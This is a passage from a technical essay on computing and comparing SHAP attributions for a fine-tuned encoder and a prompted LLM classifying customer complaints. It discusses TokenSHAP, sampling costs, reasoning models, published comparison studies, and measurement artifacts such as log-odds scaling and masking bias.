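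The similarity measure compares the words in the two responses and gives rare words more weight. If the LLM answers with a single-token label, the similarity is 1 for the same label and 0 for a different one, so TokenSHAP uses the crudest of the label scores. The measure is less reliable for longer answers. With plain word counts, "This is a complaint" has a similarity of 0.89 to "This is not a complaint" but only 0.25 to "The customer is unhappy". Weighting rare words changes these numbers but doesn't make the measure sensitive to meaning. When using TokenSHAP on a classifier, it is therefore better to have the LLM answer with the label alone.

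Despite its name, TokenSHAP doesn't estimate Shapley values. The three-word text "still no refund" illustrates the difference. Suppose the LLM answers "complaint" if the text contains "refund" and at least one of the other two words, and "other" otherwise. The score is 1 for "complaint" and 0 for "other".

| Word | Mean with the word | Mean without it | Difference | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
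| refund | 3/4 | 0 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| still | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| no | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/6 |

The difference between the means, which together cover all eight coalitions, is the Banzhaf value, a measure of voting power from the same branch of game theory. It gives a weight of 1/4 to each of the four coalitions a word could join, whereas the Shapley value gives 1/3 to the empty text, 1/6 to each single word and 1/3 to the pair. The Banzhaf values violate efficiency because they add up to 1.25, although the full text scores only 1 more than the empty one. Normalising them to add up to 1 gives 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20, which still aren't the Shapley values.

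For longer texts, the Shapley and Banzhaf values weight coalition sizes quite differently. In a text of 100 words, the Shapley value gives the same total weight to each coalition size, from the empty text to all 99 other words. The Banzhaf value gives about 96% of its weight to coalitions with 40 to 59 of the other words, so it reflects almost nothing of a word's effect in a nearly complete message.

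In *TextGenSHAP*, Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues (2023) tried both weightings on LLMs that answer questions from a collection of documents. They ranked the documents by these values and measured how well the ranking retrieved the relevant ones. On one dataset, the scores were 88.5 for Shapley values, 88.6 for Banzhaf values and 88.7 for a version of the Banzhaf value that keeps only about 10% of the text in each coalition. The choice of weights mattered much more on a second dataset, where these methods scored 77.3, 78.2 and 82.4, respectively, and the original order scored 80.2.

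A second problem with TokenSHAP is that including every prompt that lacks one word inflates the values. Suppose a 100-word text has 100 such prompts and 200 random coalitions, the response never changes when a single word is missing, and the random coalitions have an average similarity of 0.3. A word that has no effect is present in 99 of the prompts that lack one word and absent from the other. The mean similarity is about 0.65 with the word and 0.31 without it, so the word gets a value of 0.34. Every other word's value is inflated by a similar amount, which makes the real differences between words look small.

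Horovicz and Goldshmidt tested TokenSHAP by inserting random words into prompts. The original words scored 0.033 higher on average than the inserted ones, but a baseline that assigned importance at random gave a difference of 0.017, when it should have shown none. A difference about half the size of TokenSHAP's can therefore arise by chance, although Horovicz and Goldshmidt conclude that the method clearly distinguishes the two kinds of word. They also found that adding random coalitions to the leave-one-out prompts improved the estimates only when they sampled at least 40% of all coalitions, which is about 419,000 calls for a 20-word prompt.

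### When the same text gets different answers

An encoder returns the same probabilities each time it classifies a given text, whereas an LLM may answer "complaint" once and "other" the next. *llmSHAP* analyzes how this variation affects Shapley values.

In "not good", the formula uses the score for "good" twice. The score has a plus sign in the value of "good", which measures the effect of adding "good" to the empty text, and a minus sign in the value of "not", which measures the effect of adding "not" to "good". The two terms cancel in the sum of the values, which is why efficiency holds. If the program calls the LLM separately for each use, it might get "positive" (1) the first time and "negative" (0) the second. Each use has a weight of one half, so the sum is then off by 0.5.

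The remedy is to call the LLM once for each coalition and reuse the stored score. Efficiency then holds exactly, and 10 words require 1,024 calls instead of 10,240. Permutation sampling already uses each output for two neighbouring steps of an ordering, so it needs to store only the scores that several orderings share.

*llmSHAP* points out that averaging several new outputs each time a coalition's value is needed reduces the noise but doesn't restore efficiency. Storing each coalition's average and reusing it does both, since the proof requires only that each coalition has one fixed value.

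SHAP values can add up as efficiency requires and still be inaccurate. If the one stored answer for a coalition was a fluke, it affects every word value calculated from it. *llmSHAP* also warns that stored outputs can make the LLM look more predictable than it is. A simple check is to repeat the whole calculation with new outputs and see which words keep their rank.

### Longer answers

An LLM may answer with a sentence even when the prompt asks for a label. SHAP then produces a separate set of values for each output token. Parcalabescu and Frank combine them in a method called CC-SHAP. For each output token *t*, they divide the value of every input token *j* by the sum of all absolute values, and then average over the *T* output tokens:

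$$r_j^t = \frac{\phi_j^t}{\sum_i |\phi_i^t|}, \qquad c_j = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} r_j^t$$

SHAP values can be computed once for the LLM's answer and once for its explanation. The cosine similarity between the two sets of values, which ranges from −1 to 1, shows whether the same input tokens influence both.

The division makes sets of values comparable even if their scales differ, so it could also help when comparing an encoder with an LLM. However, it gives an output token that hardly depends on the text as much weight as the label. Suppose the answer is "Definitely complaint". For "Definitely", the word "please" has a value of 0.01 and "nobody" has 0. For "complaint", "please" has 0 and "nobody" has 2. The values add up to 0.01 for "please" and 2 for "nobody", but CC-SHAP gives both words 0.5. For classification, it is better to explain only the label token or, if the label's position varies,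 to rewrite the prompt.

### Models that reason first

Some LLMs write hundreds of words of reasoning before the label. In the refund example, the reasoning might include the sentence "The customer has been waiting three weeks without a reply." When SHAP removes "nobody has answered" from the message, the analyst can either keep this reasoning or have the LLM write new reasoning for the shorter message.

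With *r*\* for the reasoning that the LLM wrote for the full text, the two value functions are

$$v_{\text{fixed}}(S) = P(y \mid S, r^*), \qquad v_{\text{new}}(S) = \sum_r P(r \mid S)\,P(y \mid S, r)$$

Keeping the original reasoning when words are removed from the message measures what those words still add once the reasoning is there. Generating new reasoning measures their whole effect, including their effect on the reasoning. Suppose the probability of "complaint" is 0.98 for the full message. Removing "nobody has answered" might lower it only to 0.97 with the old reasoning, which still mentions the missing reply, but to 0.40 with new reasoning.

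Generating new reasoning for each masked version of the text allows a better comparison with an encoder, because the encoder's SHAP values also cover everything that happens between the text and the label. Keeping the reasoning fixed is useful for the narrower question of whether the label follows from the reasoning alone.

A team can easily hold the reasoning fixed by accident. *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* describes the usual procedure for long outputs, which is to compute the SHAP values for the first output token, add that token to the input, and keep it fixed while computing the values for the next token, repeating this for each token in the output. By the time the procedure reaches the label, the whole reasoning is part of the fixed input. The team could then get SHAP values near zero for every word of the message and wrongly conclude that the LLM ignores the text.

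Deliberately holding the reasoning fixed requires access to it. Anthropic's OpenAI-compatible interface doesn't return Claude's reasoning, and Anthropic's own API offers only a summary. Generating new reasoning is always possible, but the label's probability is often close to 0 or 1 once the reasoning is complete. Most of the uncertainty comes from which reasoning the LLM writes, so a single call gives a noisy estimate of *v*<sub>new</sub>, even if log-probabilities are available.

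Current Claude models also vary whether and how long they reason depending on the input. They may answer a clear message immediately but reason at length about a confusing fragment of it. Part of the difference between the two scores then comes from the extra reasoning rather than the missing words. Turning reasoning off, where the provider allows it, solves this, but the SHAP values then explain a different classifier, which may be less accurate than the one the company uses.

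### The number of calls

*llmSHAP* includes a method that needs fewer model calls. It moves a window over the text and computes Shapley values only for the words inside it, with the rest of the text present. It then averages each word's values over all windows that contain it. This keeps most of the text readable, but it violates the Shapley properties of efficiency and symmetry. The following table compares the number of calls for a text of 100 words, assuming that one call gives a usable score and that the program stores every score.

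| Method | Calls |
|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 101 |
| Sample size used in CC-SHAP | 201 |
| Window of three words | 396 |
| Partition explainer, default budget | 500 |
| Permutation sampling, 10 orders | 992 |
| Ten phrases as players, all coalitions | 1,024 |
| Permutation sampling, 100 orders | 9,902 |
| 100 words as players, all coalitions | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

At the price and speed that Piccolo and colleagues reported for GPT-6 Luna, 9,902 calls cost around 20 cents and take three hours if run one after another, though the program can run many at once. An encoder needs about 17 minutes. With 25 runs for each coalition, the LLM costs about $5 per text, which is affordable for a few disputed messages but not for a whole archive.

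If the label score is a probability, running each coalition once and using 25 times as many orders is better than repeating every coalition 25 times. It takes about the same number of calls and gives a smaller error, because averaging over more orders reduces the randomness from both the LLM and the choice of order. The exceptions are the full and empty texts, which are worth running many times because every order reuses their scores.

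The crude score of 1 or 0 requires averaging over especially many orders. Suppose the LLM answers "other" for the empty text and "complaint" for the full one, and its answer changes only once as words are added back. In each order, the word that changes the answer gets the whole point and the other 99 words get zero. After 100 orders, a word with a true value of 0.05 has a standard error of about 0.02, so its estimate could easily be 0.02 or 0.08. Rankings of all but the strongest words would be unreliable.

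Reasoning multiplies the computation again. If the LLM writes 500 tokens before each label, 100 orders require about 5 million tokens for a single text.

Teams that run their own models can avoid much of this computation. Enouen and colleagues needed about 20 hours on one graphics processor to explain a single answer from an 11-billion-parameter model, using 100 orders and ten documents. They reduced this to about an hour by examining individual words only in documents and sentences that had already proved important, and by checking whether a new output matched an earlier one before generating it from scratch. With 10 orders, the calculation took about five minutes. The first shortcut gives no individual values to words in the discarded passages, so a keyword in an otherwise unimportant sentence could go unnoticed.

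The simplest way to reduce the number of model calls is to use larger players, such as phrases instead of words. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (Vitale, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) divides programming prompts into parts such as the task description and individual requirements. Its method explains an output within seconds and uses much less computation than methods that score every token. If a 100-word message is divided into ten phrases, exact Shapley values need only 1,024 calls, provided that each call returns a reliable score. The encoder should then use the same ten phrases, and the words in dispute, such as "refund" and "nobody has answered", should be in different phrases.

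## The case that different attributions show different reliance

Suppose the company now computes SHAP values for both models using the same players, masking and kind of label score, with enough samples for stable estimates. The encoder's largest value still falls on "refund" and the LLM's on "nobody has answered". The simplest explanation is that the two models rely on different words.

The mathematics partly supports this. Shapley values depend only on the scores of the coalitions, so if two models' exact values differ, the models must score at least some versions of the message differently. The models also learned the task in different ways, which is a reason to expect such differences.

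### What fine-tuning rewards

Fine-tuning teaches the encoder to use any word that helps it predict the training labels. Suppose 200 training messages contain "refund" and annotators labelled 180 of them as complaints. If the encoder used nothing else about those messages, its best log-odds for "complaint" would be ln(180/20), or about 2.2. It would learn the same weight whether customers who mention refunds are usually complaining or the company collected the messages in a month when its refund system had failed.

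The prompted LLM was not trained on those messages. It works from the word "complaint" in the instruction and from what it learned about complaints in general text, where "refund" also appears in thank-you notes and shop policies. It therefore can't pick up the chance pattern from the bad month, but it also misses the company's unwritten labelling conventions.

*Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026) compares fine-tuned encoders with prompted LLMs on sorting attacks by type. On bombings, which have a distinctive vocabulary, Gemini 3 Flash reached an F1 score of 0.95 without any labelled examples, against 0.96 for the best encoder. On the category "Unknown", the three prompted LLMs scored between 0.03 and 0.09, while the encoders scored 0.61 and 0.65. The encoders had learned from labelled examples what the human coders meant by "Unknown", so they must have been using information about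 the texts that the LLMs were not.

Fine-tuning can also make a model rely on cruder cues than it did before. In *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*, Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021) tested one encoder, RoBERTa-large, before and after fine-tuning. They prompted it by putting a mask token into the text and comparing the probabilities of words such as "yes" and "no" in that position. One task was natural language inference, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A common shortcut is to answer "yes" whenever the second sentence repeats words from the first. This fails on "The managers near the scientist resigned" and "The scientist resigned".

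| Task | Ordinary test, before → after | Test that defeats the shortcut, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Inference (MNLI) | 51.1 → 84.3 | 62.6 → 54.8 |
| Inference (SNLI) | 49.7 → 88.1 | 64.7 → 50.1 |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 35.4 → 82.1 | 51.8 → 29.6 |

The scores are accuracy for inference and F1 for duplicate questions, and the fine-tuning used 512 examples per label. On the sentence pairs with the most direct word overlap, accuracy fell below 10% where the right answer was "no" and rose to 100% where it was "yes". Penalising large changes from the original weights recovered part of the drop, raising the score on the first task from 54.8 to 60.2, but lowered the score on the ordinary test by 1.6 points.

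This is strong evidence that task training changes what a model relies on, because the architecture, size and pre-training stayed the same. The main weakness is that the untrained model was poor at the ordinary task, so it may have resisted the shortcut partly because it followed no firm pattern at all. The experiment also measured accuracy, not attributions.

The effect may depend on model size. Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, point out that earlier studies compared prompted models as large as GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) with fine-tuned ones as small as RoBERTa-large (350 million). They instead tested seven sizes of one LLM, OPT, giving each the same 16 examples either in the prompt or as training data. On a test of the word-overlap shortcut, the fine-tuned 6.7-billion-parameter models were 9 to 12 points more accurate than the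 prompted ones. At 30 billion parameters, the two were about equally accurate.

The smallest fine-tuned models relied on the shortcut, and more training data didn't help them, though it helped the larger ones. Most of the prompted models scored about the same as always guessing the most common label would, so they were not hard to beat. Still, an encoder like the company's is about as small as the models that failed. It may well depend on a keyword where a large LLM doesn't, but its size could be as much the cause as its fine-tuning.

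### Attributions at six training sizes

*Explaining Pre-Trained Language Models with Attribution Scores* (Zhou, Adel and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic comparison of attributions from fine-tuned and prompted models. (A different Zhou wrote the study of medical texts described earlier.) The 2024 paper used two tasks for which people had marked the words that justify each label: classifying tweets as positive or negative, and natural language inference with the labels "entailment", "contradiction" and "neutral".

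The models were BERT-base, BERT-large and RoBERTa-large. The fine-tuned versions had a classification layer. The prompted versions completed a sentence, for example by choosing "great" or "terrible" to follow a tweet and the words "It was". Both the fine-tuned and the prompted versions were trained on labelled examples, in six amounts from eight up to the full training set of about 12,000 tweets or 549,000 sentence pairs. Two of the three prompting methods adjusted all of the model's weights, and the third adjusted only the bias terms, a small subset of the weights.

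For each model, they computed attributions using Shapley value sampling, integrated gradients, and attention weights, which a transformer uses to combine information from different tokens. They measured plausibility by how highly each method ranked the words that humans had marked. To measure faithfulness, they masked the highest-ranked words first, in steps of 10% of the text, and recorded how quickly the model's performance fell.

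On both tasks, the prompted models' attributions were significantly more plausible than the fine-tuned models' with the two smallest training sets, but there was no significant difference with the two largest. This is probably because a new classification layer can learn very little from eight examples, whereas a prompted encoder starts with some information about what "great" means. If so, the gap on small training sets reflects a difference in competence and is weak evidence about how the models rely on keywords and context.

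With Shapley sampling, the fine-tuned models' attributions were more faithful to the model than the prompted models' at every training size, including the low-data setting, where the prompted models' attributions looked better to people.

Shapley sampling was the most plausible of the three methods on both tasks. Masking its top words hurt performance about as much as masking the words people chose, so it was also about as faithful as the human markings. This ranking may not hold generally. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that integrated gradients explained sentiment more clearly than SHAP, whose values were often noisy for single tokens, though this finding is based on inspecting examples.

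A separate, smaller test used an LLM, Vicuna, with eight examples in its prompt, and was limited to 100 texts per task because of the computation required. It compared Vicuna with a prompted RoBERTa-large whose bias terms had been tuned on eight examples, not with a conventionally fine-tuned encoder. With Shapley sampling, plausibility was 0.59 for Vicuna and 0.56 for RoBERTa on tweets, and 0.55 and 0.50 on inference. On the faithfulness measure, where lower is better, Vicuna scored 0.02 and RoBERTa 0.01 on tweets, and 0.00 and 0.11 on inference. Except for faithfulness on inference, these differences are small for 100 texts.

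Even a larger test of this kind could not show whether two models rely on the same words, because it compares each model with people, not with the other model. If people marked "nobody" and "answered", a model that ranks "nobody" first and "refund" second is just as plausible as one that ranks "answered" first and "weeks" second.

### Studies of both systems on the same texts

Few studies since then have run SHAP on both a fine-tuned encoder and a prompted LLM over the same texts. One reason is that researchers usually explain the two kinds of model differently. Valdes Gonzalez notes that attribution methods such as SHAP suit encoders well, while explanations of prompted LLMs typically rely on reasons the LLM writes after giving its answer.

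Roccabruna, Rizzoli and Riccardi (2024) report the closest match in *Will LLMs Replace the Encoder-Only Models in Temporal Relation Classification?*. The task was to decide which of two events in a news text happened first, or whether one included the other. They applied Kernel SHAP to a fine-tuned RoBERTa and to Llama2 7B, which had one example per label in its prompt, and took the five tokens with the highest values for each input. For Llama, 70% of these tokens were in the examples rather than the text to be classified. The rest were mostly near the end of the text, whereas RoBERTa's were spread fairly evenly. Roccabruna and colleagues conclude that Llama tends to use only the last few tokens because it learned to predict each token from the ones before it.

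There are reasons to doubt that conclusion. RoBERTa scored between 83 and 88 F1 on the three datasets, while Llama with this prompt scored between 22 and 42. The two models must often have chosen different labels, so many of their attributions explained different answers. The last tokens of a prompt can also raise the score of every label, as Lyu and colleagues found with star ratings.

Another experiment in the same study points to task training instead. When Roccabruna and colleagues left Llama2 7B unchanged and trained only a classification layer on its vectors for the two events, it scored 75.2 on one dataset, compared with 31.2 when prompted. Llama had evidently processed much of the relevant information, but the prompt didn't get it to use that information in its answer.

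*Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) applies Kernel SHAP and ten other methods to fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa and to prompted Qwen3 and Llama models, all on the same hate-speech datasets. It looks only at words for race, gender and religion. It also replaces these words with the equivalent for another group, such as "Muslim" with "Christian", and measures the average change in the probability of the predicted label.

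| Words replaced | BERT, fine-tuned | Qwen3-4B, prompted |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 3.2 points | 2.6 points |
| Gender | 0.7 points | 2.4 points |
| Religion | 1.3 points | 3.3 points |

These two models do rely on identity words to different degrees, but for gender and religion it is the prompted LLM that relies on them more. The idea that encoders respond to keywords and LLMs to context is therefore not a safe general rule. An LLM brings associations from its pre-training, and some of those are with single words. (Part of the gap could come from BERT being more confident, since probabilities near 0 or 1 move less.)

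Attributions worked well for finding the texts on which a given model was sensitive to identity words, although Kernel SHAP was not among the best methods. Attributions were much less reliable for ranking models by that sensitivity. Even among versions of the same encoder, the version with the smallest attributions to identity words often wasn't the one whose output changed least when those words were replaced. Wang and colleagues suggest that training a model to be less biased also changes how attributions behave. If so, comparing the size of a word's SHAP value between two models is riskier than comparing it between two texts within one model.

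A third study found signs that the two kinds of model rely on some of the same sentences. In *From Scoring to Explanations*, Bueno, Bühler and colleagues (2026) used fine-tuned encoders and prompted LLMs to rate the quality of teachers' feedback in classroom transcripts on a scale from 1 to 7. They computed sentence-level SHAP values for the encoders, then deleted the ten highest-ranked sentences. The deletions affected the LLMs' ratings as well as the encoders'. Sentences that the LLMs named as important had a smaller and less consistent influence.

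If both kinds of model respond to the same sentences, their reliance must overlap to some extent, but they could still rely on different phrases within a sentence. In the refund message, both disputed phrases are in the same sentence. Bueno and colleagues also didn't compute SHAP values for the LLMs, and those values might have ranked other sentences higher.

### Loans, bankruptcies and licences

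The most detailed SHAP comparisons of trained and prompted models use tables instead of texts. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025) compares models that predicted whether borrowers would repay their loans from 21 features, such as income and interest rate. The trained model was LightGBM, a combination of many small decision trees, which learned from about 317,000 loans. Three LLMs with 7 to 9 billion parameters received the same features as a list of names and values, without examples, and had to state the probability of full repayment.

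AlMarri, Marti and colleagues estimated SHAP values for 250 loans, using four random orders per loan. They report that the models largely agreed on which features were important but ranked them differently. The lender's grade, from A to G, had the largest average SHAP value for every LLM but came last of the ten features they list for LightGBM.

In the published averages for those ten features, the rank correlation between any two of the LLMs is between 0.67 and 0.77, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation between LightGBM and any of the LLMs is between −0.09 and 0.04. The LLMs come from three different companies, yet their feature rankings are similar to one another and not to LightGBM's. Random error in the SHAP estimates could not produce that pattern.

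However, much of the disagreement concerns one piece of information, the lender's rating. LightGBM's top feature was the sub-grade, which runs from A1 to G5 and includes the grade. Adding the two features' SHAP values puts the lender's rating first for all four models and raises LightGBM's correlation with the LLMs to between 0.38 and 0.55. The sum only roughly approximates recomputing the SHAP values with the rating as a single player, but it suggests that the LLMs and LightGBM relied on the same judgement by the lender and took it from different columns. Text has the same problem whenever two words carry the same information, such as "refund" and "reimbursed".

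The interest rate is a better candidate for a real difference. A higher rate lowered the predicted chance of repayment for all three LLMs but raised it for LightGBM. The LLMs' result fits the general knowledge that lenders charge risky borrowers more. LightGBM had learned from the data how well the sub-grade predicts repayment, so it may have used the interest rate only to correct that prediction. This difference is what one would expect if the LLMs start from the meaning of the feature names and LightGBM starts from the patterns in its training data.

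AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, extended the comparison to four LLMs and three tasks. For each LLM, they calculated Kendall's τ between its ranking of the features and LightGBM's. τ is the share of feature pairs that both models rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. They also counted how often a feature pushed both models' predictions in the same direction.

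| Task | Average τ | Range over four LLMs | Same direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company bankruptcy | 0.04 | −0.04 to 0.12 | 55% |
| Loan repayment | 0.15 | 0.00 to 0.28 | 60% |
| Expiry of finance licences | −0.19 | −0.35 to 0.03 | 58% |

Unrelated rankings would have an average τ of 0, and unrelated sets of directions would match about half the time. With only 15 to 21 features per task, none of the 12 correlations clearly differs from zero. AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues conclude that the LLMs' classification process differs greatly from LightGBM's.

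The LLMs did poorly on these tasks, though. Their average ROC-AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, ranged from 0.53 to 0.64. Guessing gives 0.5, and two of the LLMs scored below that on licences. A model that can barely do a task will have a different feature ranking from one that can. The LLMs were also small and are now old, so current ones might agree more with LightGBM.

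Tables also avoid the unnatural fragments that masking creates in text, since replacing one value in a loan record still leaves a complete record. The results support the general idea that a trained model and a prompted model can use the same input differently. However, LightGBM is not an encoder and has no language pretraining, so the contrast is probably more extreme than it would be between BERT and an LLM.

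### What the LLMs said about their own features

Both studies also asked the LLMs whether each feature has a positive, negative or neutral impact, and compared these self-explanations with the SHAP values. On the three tasks, the answers matched the direction of the SHAP values for 25% to 50% of features, depending on the LLM, while guessing among the three answers would give about 33%. Asking for a short justification as well raised the match to between 29% and 57%.

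AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues suspect that the LLMs based their answers on words such as "profit" and "cash" in the feature names. The wording of the question may also have caused errors. In the bankruptcy task, the positive class was bankruptcy, so a "positive" impact could mean either that a feature makes bankruptcy more likely or that it is good for the company. The LLMs also saw only the name of a feature, not a particular company, so they were stating a general expectation rather than explaining a decision they had made.

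The loan study found closer agreement on the two features it examined in detail. According to the explanations that all three LLMs generated, a lower credit rating and a high debt-to-income ratio both reduce the chance of repayment. The SHAP values for all three matched on credit rating, but those for Gemma-2-9B were positive at high debt-to-income ratios. A company that switches to an LLM therefore can't confirm a difference in reliance just by asking the LLM what it relies on.

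### Four possible reasons for a difference

The company's two models differ in architecture, size, pre-training and task training. Any of these could explain a difference in their attributions, and comparing the two models can't show which factor is responsible. The difference may also have another cause, since *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) found different SHAP patterns even in two transformers built for the same task.

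What the company should do next depends on why "refund" dominates. If the training messages are the cause, collecting better ones may solve the problem, and fine-tuning an LLM on the old ones could reproduce it. If the encoder is too small to do better, new messages may not help.

Fine-tuned LLMs are useful here because they have the architecture of an LLM but are trained on the classification task, as the encoders are. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Bobe, Vetaw and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned three LLMs to label emails as "SPAM" or "LEGIT". The best was Gemma 2 9B, whose F1 score on a mixture of three email collections rose from 0.50 with prompting alone to 0.91 after fine-tuning.

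They then used the Partition explainer on some of Gemma's errors. Gemma had labelled a computer security newsletter as legitimate, and "Security" and "Industry News" had pushed the score towards legitimate more strongly than "FREE" and "SPONSOR" had pushed it towards spam. In other emails, "MONEY" and "Opportunity" were strong signs of spam. Bobe and colleagues conclude that Gemma had learned to treat a formal, corporate style as a sign of legitimacy, because much of its training data came from the energy company Enron's email archive.

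If that is right, a fine-tuned LLM can depend on surface features just as an encoder can. But the evidence is a handful of hand-picked emails. The newsletter may not have been misclassified, since the study also found many wrong labels in its data, including obvious scams marked as legitimate. Rewriting the newsletter in a casual style would have tested the explanation directly. Without SHAP values for Gemma before fine-tuning, we can't tell whether the training created this dependence or Gemma already had it.

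*Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Classify Pull Request-Issue Alignments* (2026) has a similar gap, because it reports no SHAP values for the same LLM when prompted. The paper uses SHAP on CodeLlama-7B, an LLM for programming, to see which fields of a proposed code change affect the label. It trains only the classification layers on top of the LLM and keeps the LLM's own weights fixed.

The table below sorts the text studies by model type and training type. "Accuracy only" means that a study measured performance but not attributions for that combination.

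| | Fine-tuned on the task | Prompted |
|---|---|---|
| **Encoder** | Zhou, Adel and colleagues; Roccabruna and colleagues; Wang and colleagues; Bueno and colleagues; Utama and colleagues (accuracy only) | Zhou, Adel and colleagues (with some task training); Utama and colleagues (accuracy only) |
| **LLM** | Bobe and colleagues; *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Classify Pull Request-Issue Alignments* (classification layers only); Mosbach and colleagues (accuracy only) | Zhou, Adel and colleagues (Vicuna); Roccabruna and colleagues; Wang and colleagues; Mosbach and colleagues (accuracy only) |

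The two credit-risk studies belong with the prompted LLMs, but LightGBM fits neither row. The DeBERTa model that classified medical abstracts without task training is closest to the prompted encoders.

Cells in the same row differ only in task training, provided that they use the same model. Cells in the same column differ in architecture, and usually in size and pre-training too. The company is comparing the top-left cell with the bottom-right cell, which differ in all of these ways. None of these studies computed SHAP values for all four combinations on the same texts.

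*Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) demonstrates a comparison along the bottom row. It computes integrated gradients for the same prompt on one LLM before and after fine-tuning, then subtracts the first set of values from the second. In its example, "headache" had the largest attribution after fine-tuning, but "mild" had gained the most. Three separate fine-tuning runs gave the same result. Looking only at the fine-tuned model's top word would have missed the main effect of the training.

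The company could do the same with SHAP and an open-weight LLM. It would compute SHAP values for the refund message with the prompt alone, fine-tune the LLM on the encoder's training messages, and compute the values again with the same prompt and masking. If the value of "refund" rises sharply, the training messages are the likely cause. If it barely changes, the encoder's size, architecture or pre-training becomes a more likely explanation.

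## The case that different attributions come from the measurement

SHAP divides whatever number the analyst chooses as the label score among the words of a message. Two classifiers that weigh the words in the same proportions can therefore still get different attributions if their scores are defined differently.

### The same weights on two scales

Suppose "refund" adds 4 to the encoder's log-odds of "complaint" and "nobody has answered" adds 1. In the LLM, they add 12 and 3. Both models have log-odds of 0 when both phrases are missing, and neither phrase changes the other's effect. With both phrases present, the LLM's log-odds are three times the encoder's, but both models weigh the keyword and its context 4 to 1. SHAP values in log-odds correctly give "refund" 80% of the total in each model.

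The probabilities for the same four versions of the text are as follows.

| Phrases present | Encoder | LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| "refund" | 0.982 | 0.99999 |
| "nobody has answered" | 0.731 | 0.953 |
| Both | 0.993 | 0.9999997 |

In the encoder, "refund" raises the probability by 0.482 if it is added first and by 0.262 if it is added second, so its SHAP value is the average, 0.372. "Nobody has answered" gets the average of 0.231 and 0.011, or 0.121, which leaves "refund" with 75% of the total. In the LLM, the same calculation gives 0.274 for "refund" and 0.226 for "nobody has answered", so the share for "refund" is 55%.

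The keyword's share is lower for the LLM because either phrase alone brings that model close to certainty, so the other can add little. As confidence grows, the two phrases' shares each approach 50%. A company reading these values would conclude that the encoder depends mainly on a keyword while the LLM also uses the context, although both models weigh the phrases identically. If the encoder were the more confident model, the company would make the opposite mistake.

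The starting score matters too. If the LLM started at log-odds of −12 instead of 0, the keyword's share would be 76%.

With two players, switching between log-odds and probability changes the shares but not the order, whereas with three it can reverse the order even within one model. Suppose "refund" always adds 1 to the log-odds and "three weeks ago" always adds 3. "Nobody has answered" adds 3 only if "three weeks ago" is also present. The log-odds are again 0 when all three are missing.

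| Phrase | SHAP value in log-odds | SHAP value in probability |
|---|---|---|
| three weeks ago | 4.5 | 0.365 |
| nobody has answered | 1.5 | 0.013 |
| refund | 1.0 | 0.121 |

"Nobody has answered" gets a larger attribution than "refund" when SHAP is computed on log-odds, but "refund" gets about nine times as much when it is computed on probabilities. This is because "nobody has answered" has an effect only when "three weeks ago" has already raised the probability to 0.95. Using probabilities can therefore make an interaction look small if it occurs where the model is already confident.

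It is usually best to explain the log-odds of both models and compare each word's share of the total rather than its raw value. If an LLM returns only labels, the company can't get reliable log-odds when the LLM is nearly certain, but it can still adjust the encoder. Temperature scaling, a standard way to correct a model's confidence, divides all its log-odds by one constant, which leaves a two-label classifier's labels unchanged. In the first example, dividing the encoder's log-odds by one third would make its probabilities match the LLM's. With real models, the company could choose the constant that makes the two models equally confident on average over a few hundred messages.

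### Masked texts unlike anything in training

Matching the scale doesn't help if the two models respond differently to missing words. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) gives a simple example. Suppose a developer fine-tunes BERT to classify single words as positive or negative, then explains an output by replacing the word with the mask token. The attribution is the word's score minus the score of a lone mask token. The training examples never included a lone mask token, so its score depends mainly on BERT's state before fine-tuning, the training settings and the random seed.

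Hase and colleagues object that people expect an attribution to show what the model learned from its data, while part of the number comes from something else. They don't say that the attribution is miscalculated, since BERT does give the mask token that score.

The output for a message with all its words removed can easily differ between an encoder and an LLM. One reason is that BERT was pretrained with mask tokens. Another is that the LLM's instruction still asks about a customer message, so "other" is a sensible answer when the message is empty. An encoder given only mask tokens has no such instruction and might return almost any probability.

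Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, studied a systematic version of this problem called "missingness bias", in which masking tends to push predictions towards one class even when the important evidence remains. In one example, a model correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan, but blacking out regions away from the tumour changes its answer to "healthy".

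They measured the bias by comparing how often a model predicts each class on full and masked inputs. Their tests included Llama-3.1-8B on medical exam questions, with the string "UNKWORDS" in place of the masked words. The bias varied with the share of the input they masked, so a separate correction for each share worked better than a single correction for all of them.

If such a bias depends only on the number of missing words, it adds the same amount to every word's SHAP value. This is because Shapley values are linear, so the bias adds its own Shapley values to the others, and these are equal for every word by symmetry.

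Suppose the LLM uses only the word "refund", which adds 3 to the log-odds, and masking itself lowers the log-odds, by up to 6 when all 12 words of the refund message are missing. Each word then gets an extra 0.5. "Refund" has 3.5 of the 9 points, or 39%, and the 11 other words share 61%. An encoder with the same response to "refund" but no masking bias would give it 100%. The LLM would seem to draw on the whole message, but the 61% comes only from its shift towards "other" as words are masked.

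This kind of bias can turn a small negative value positive, but it doesn't change the ranking of the words. A bias that depends on which words are missing, or where, can also change the ranking.

The company can check for the problem by masking a random half of the words in a few hundred messages and counting the labels each model assigns. Some drop in complaint labels is reasonable, because half a message contains less evidence of a complaint. But if the share of messages labeled as complaints falls from 40% to 5% for the LLM and from 40% to 30% for the encoder, their SHAP values are not comparable yet.

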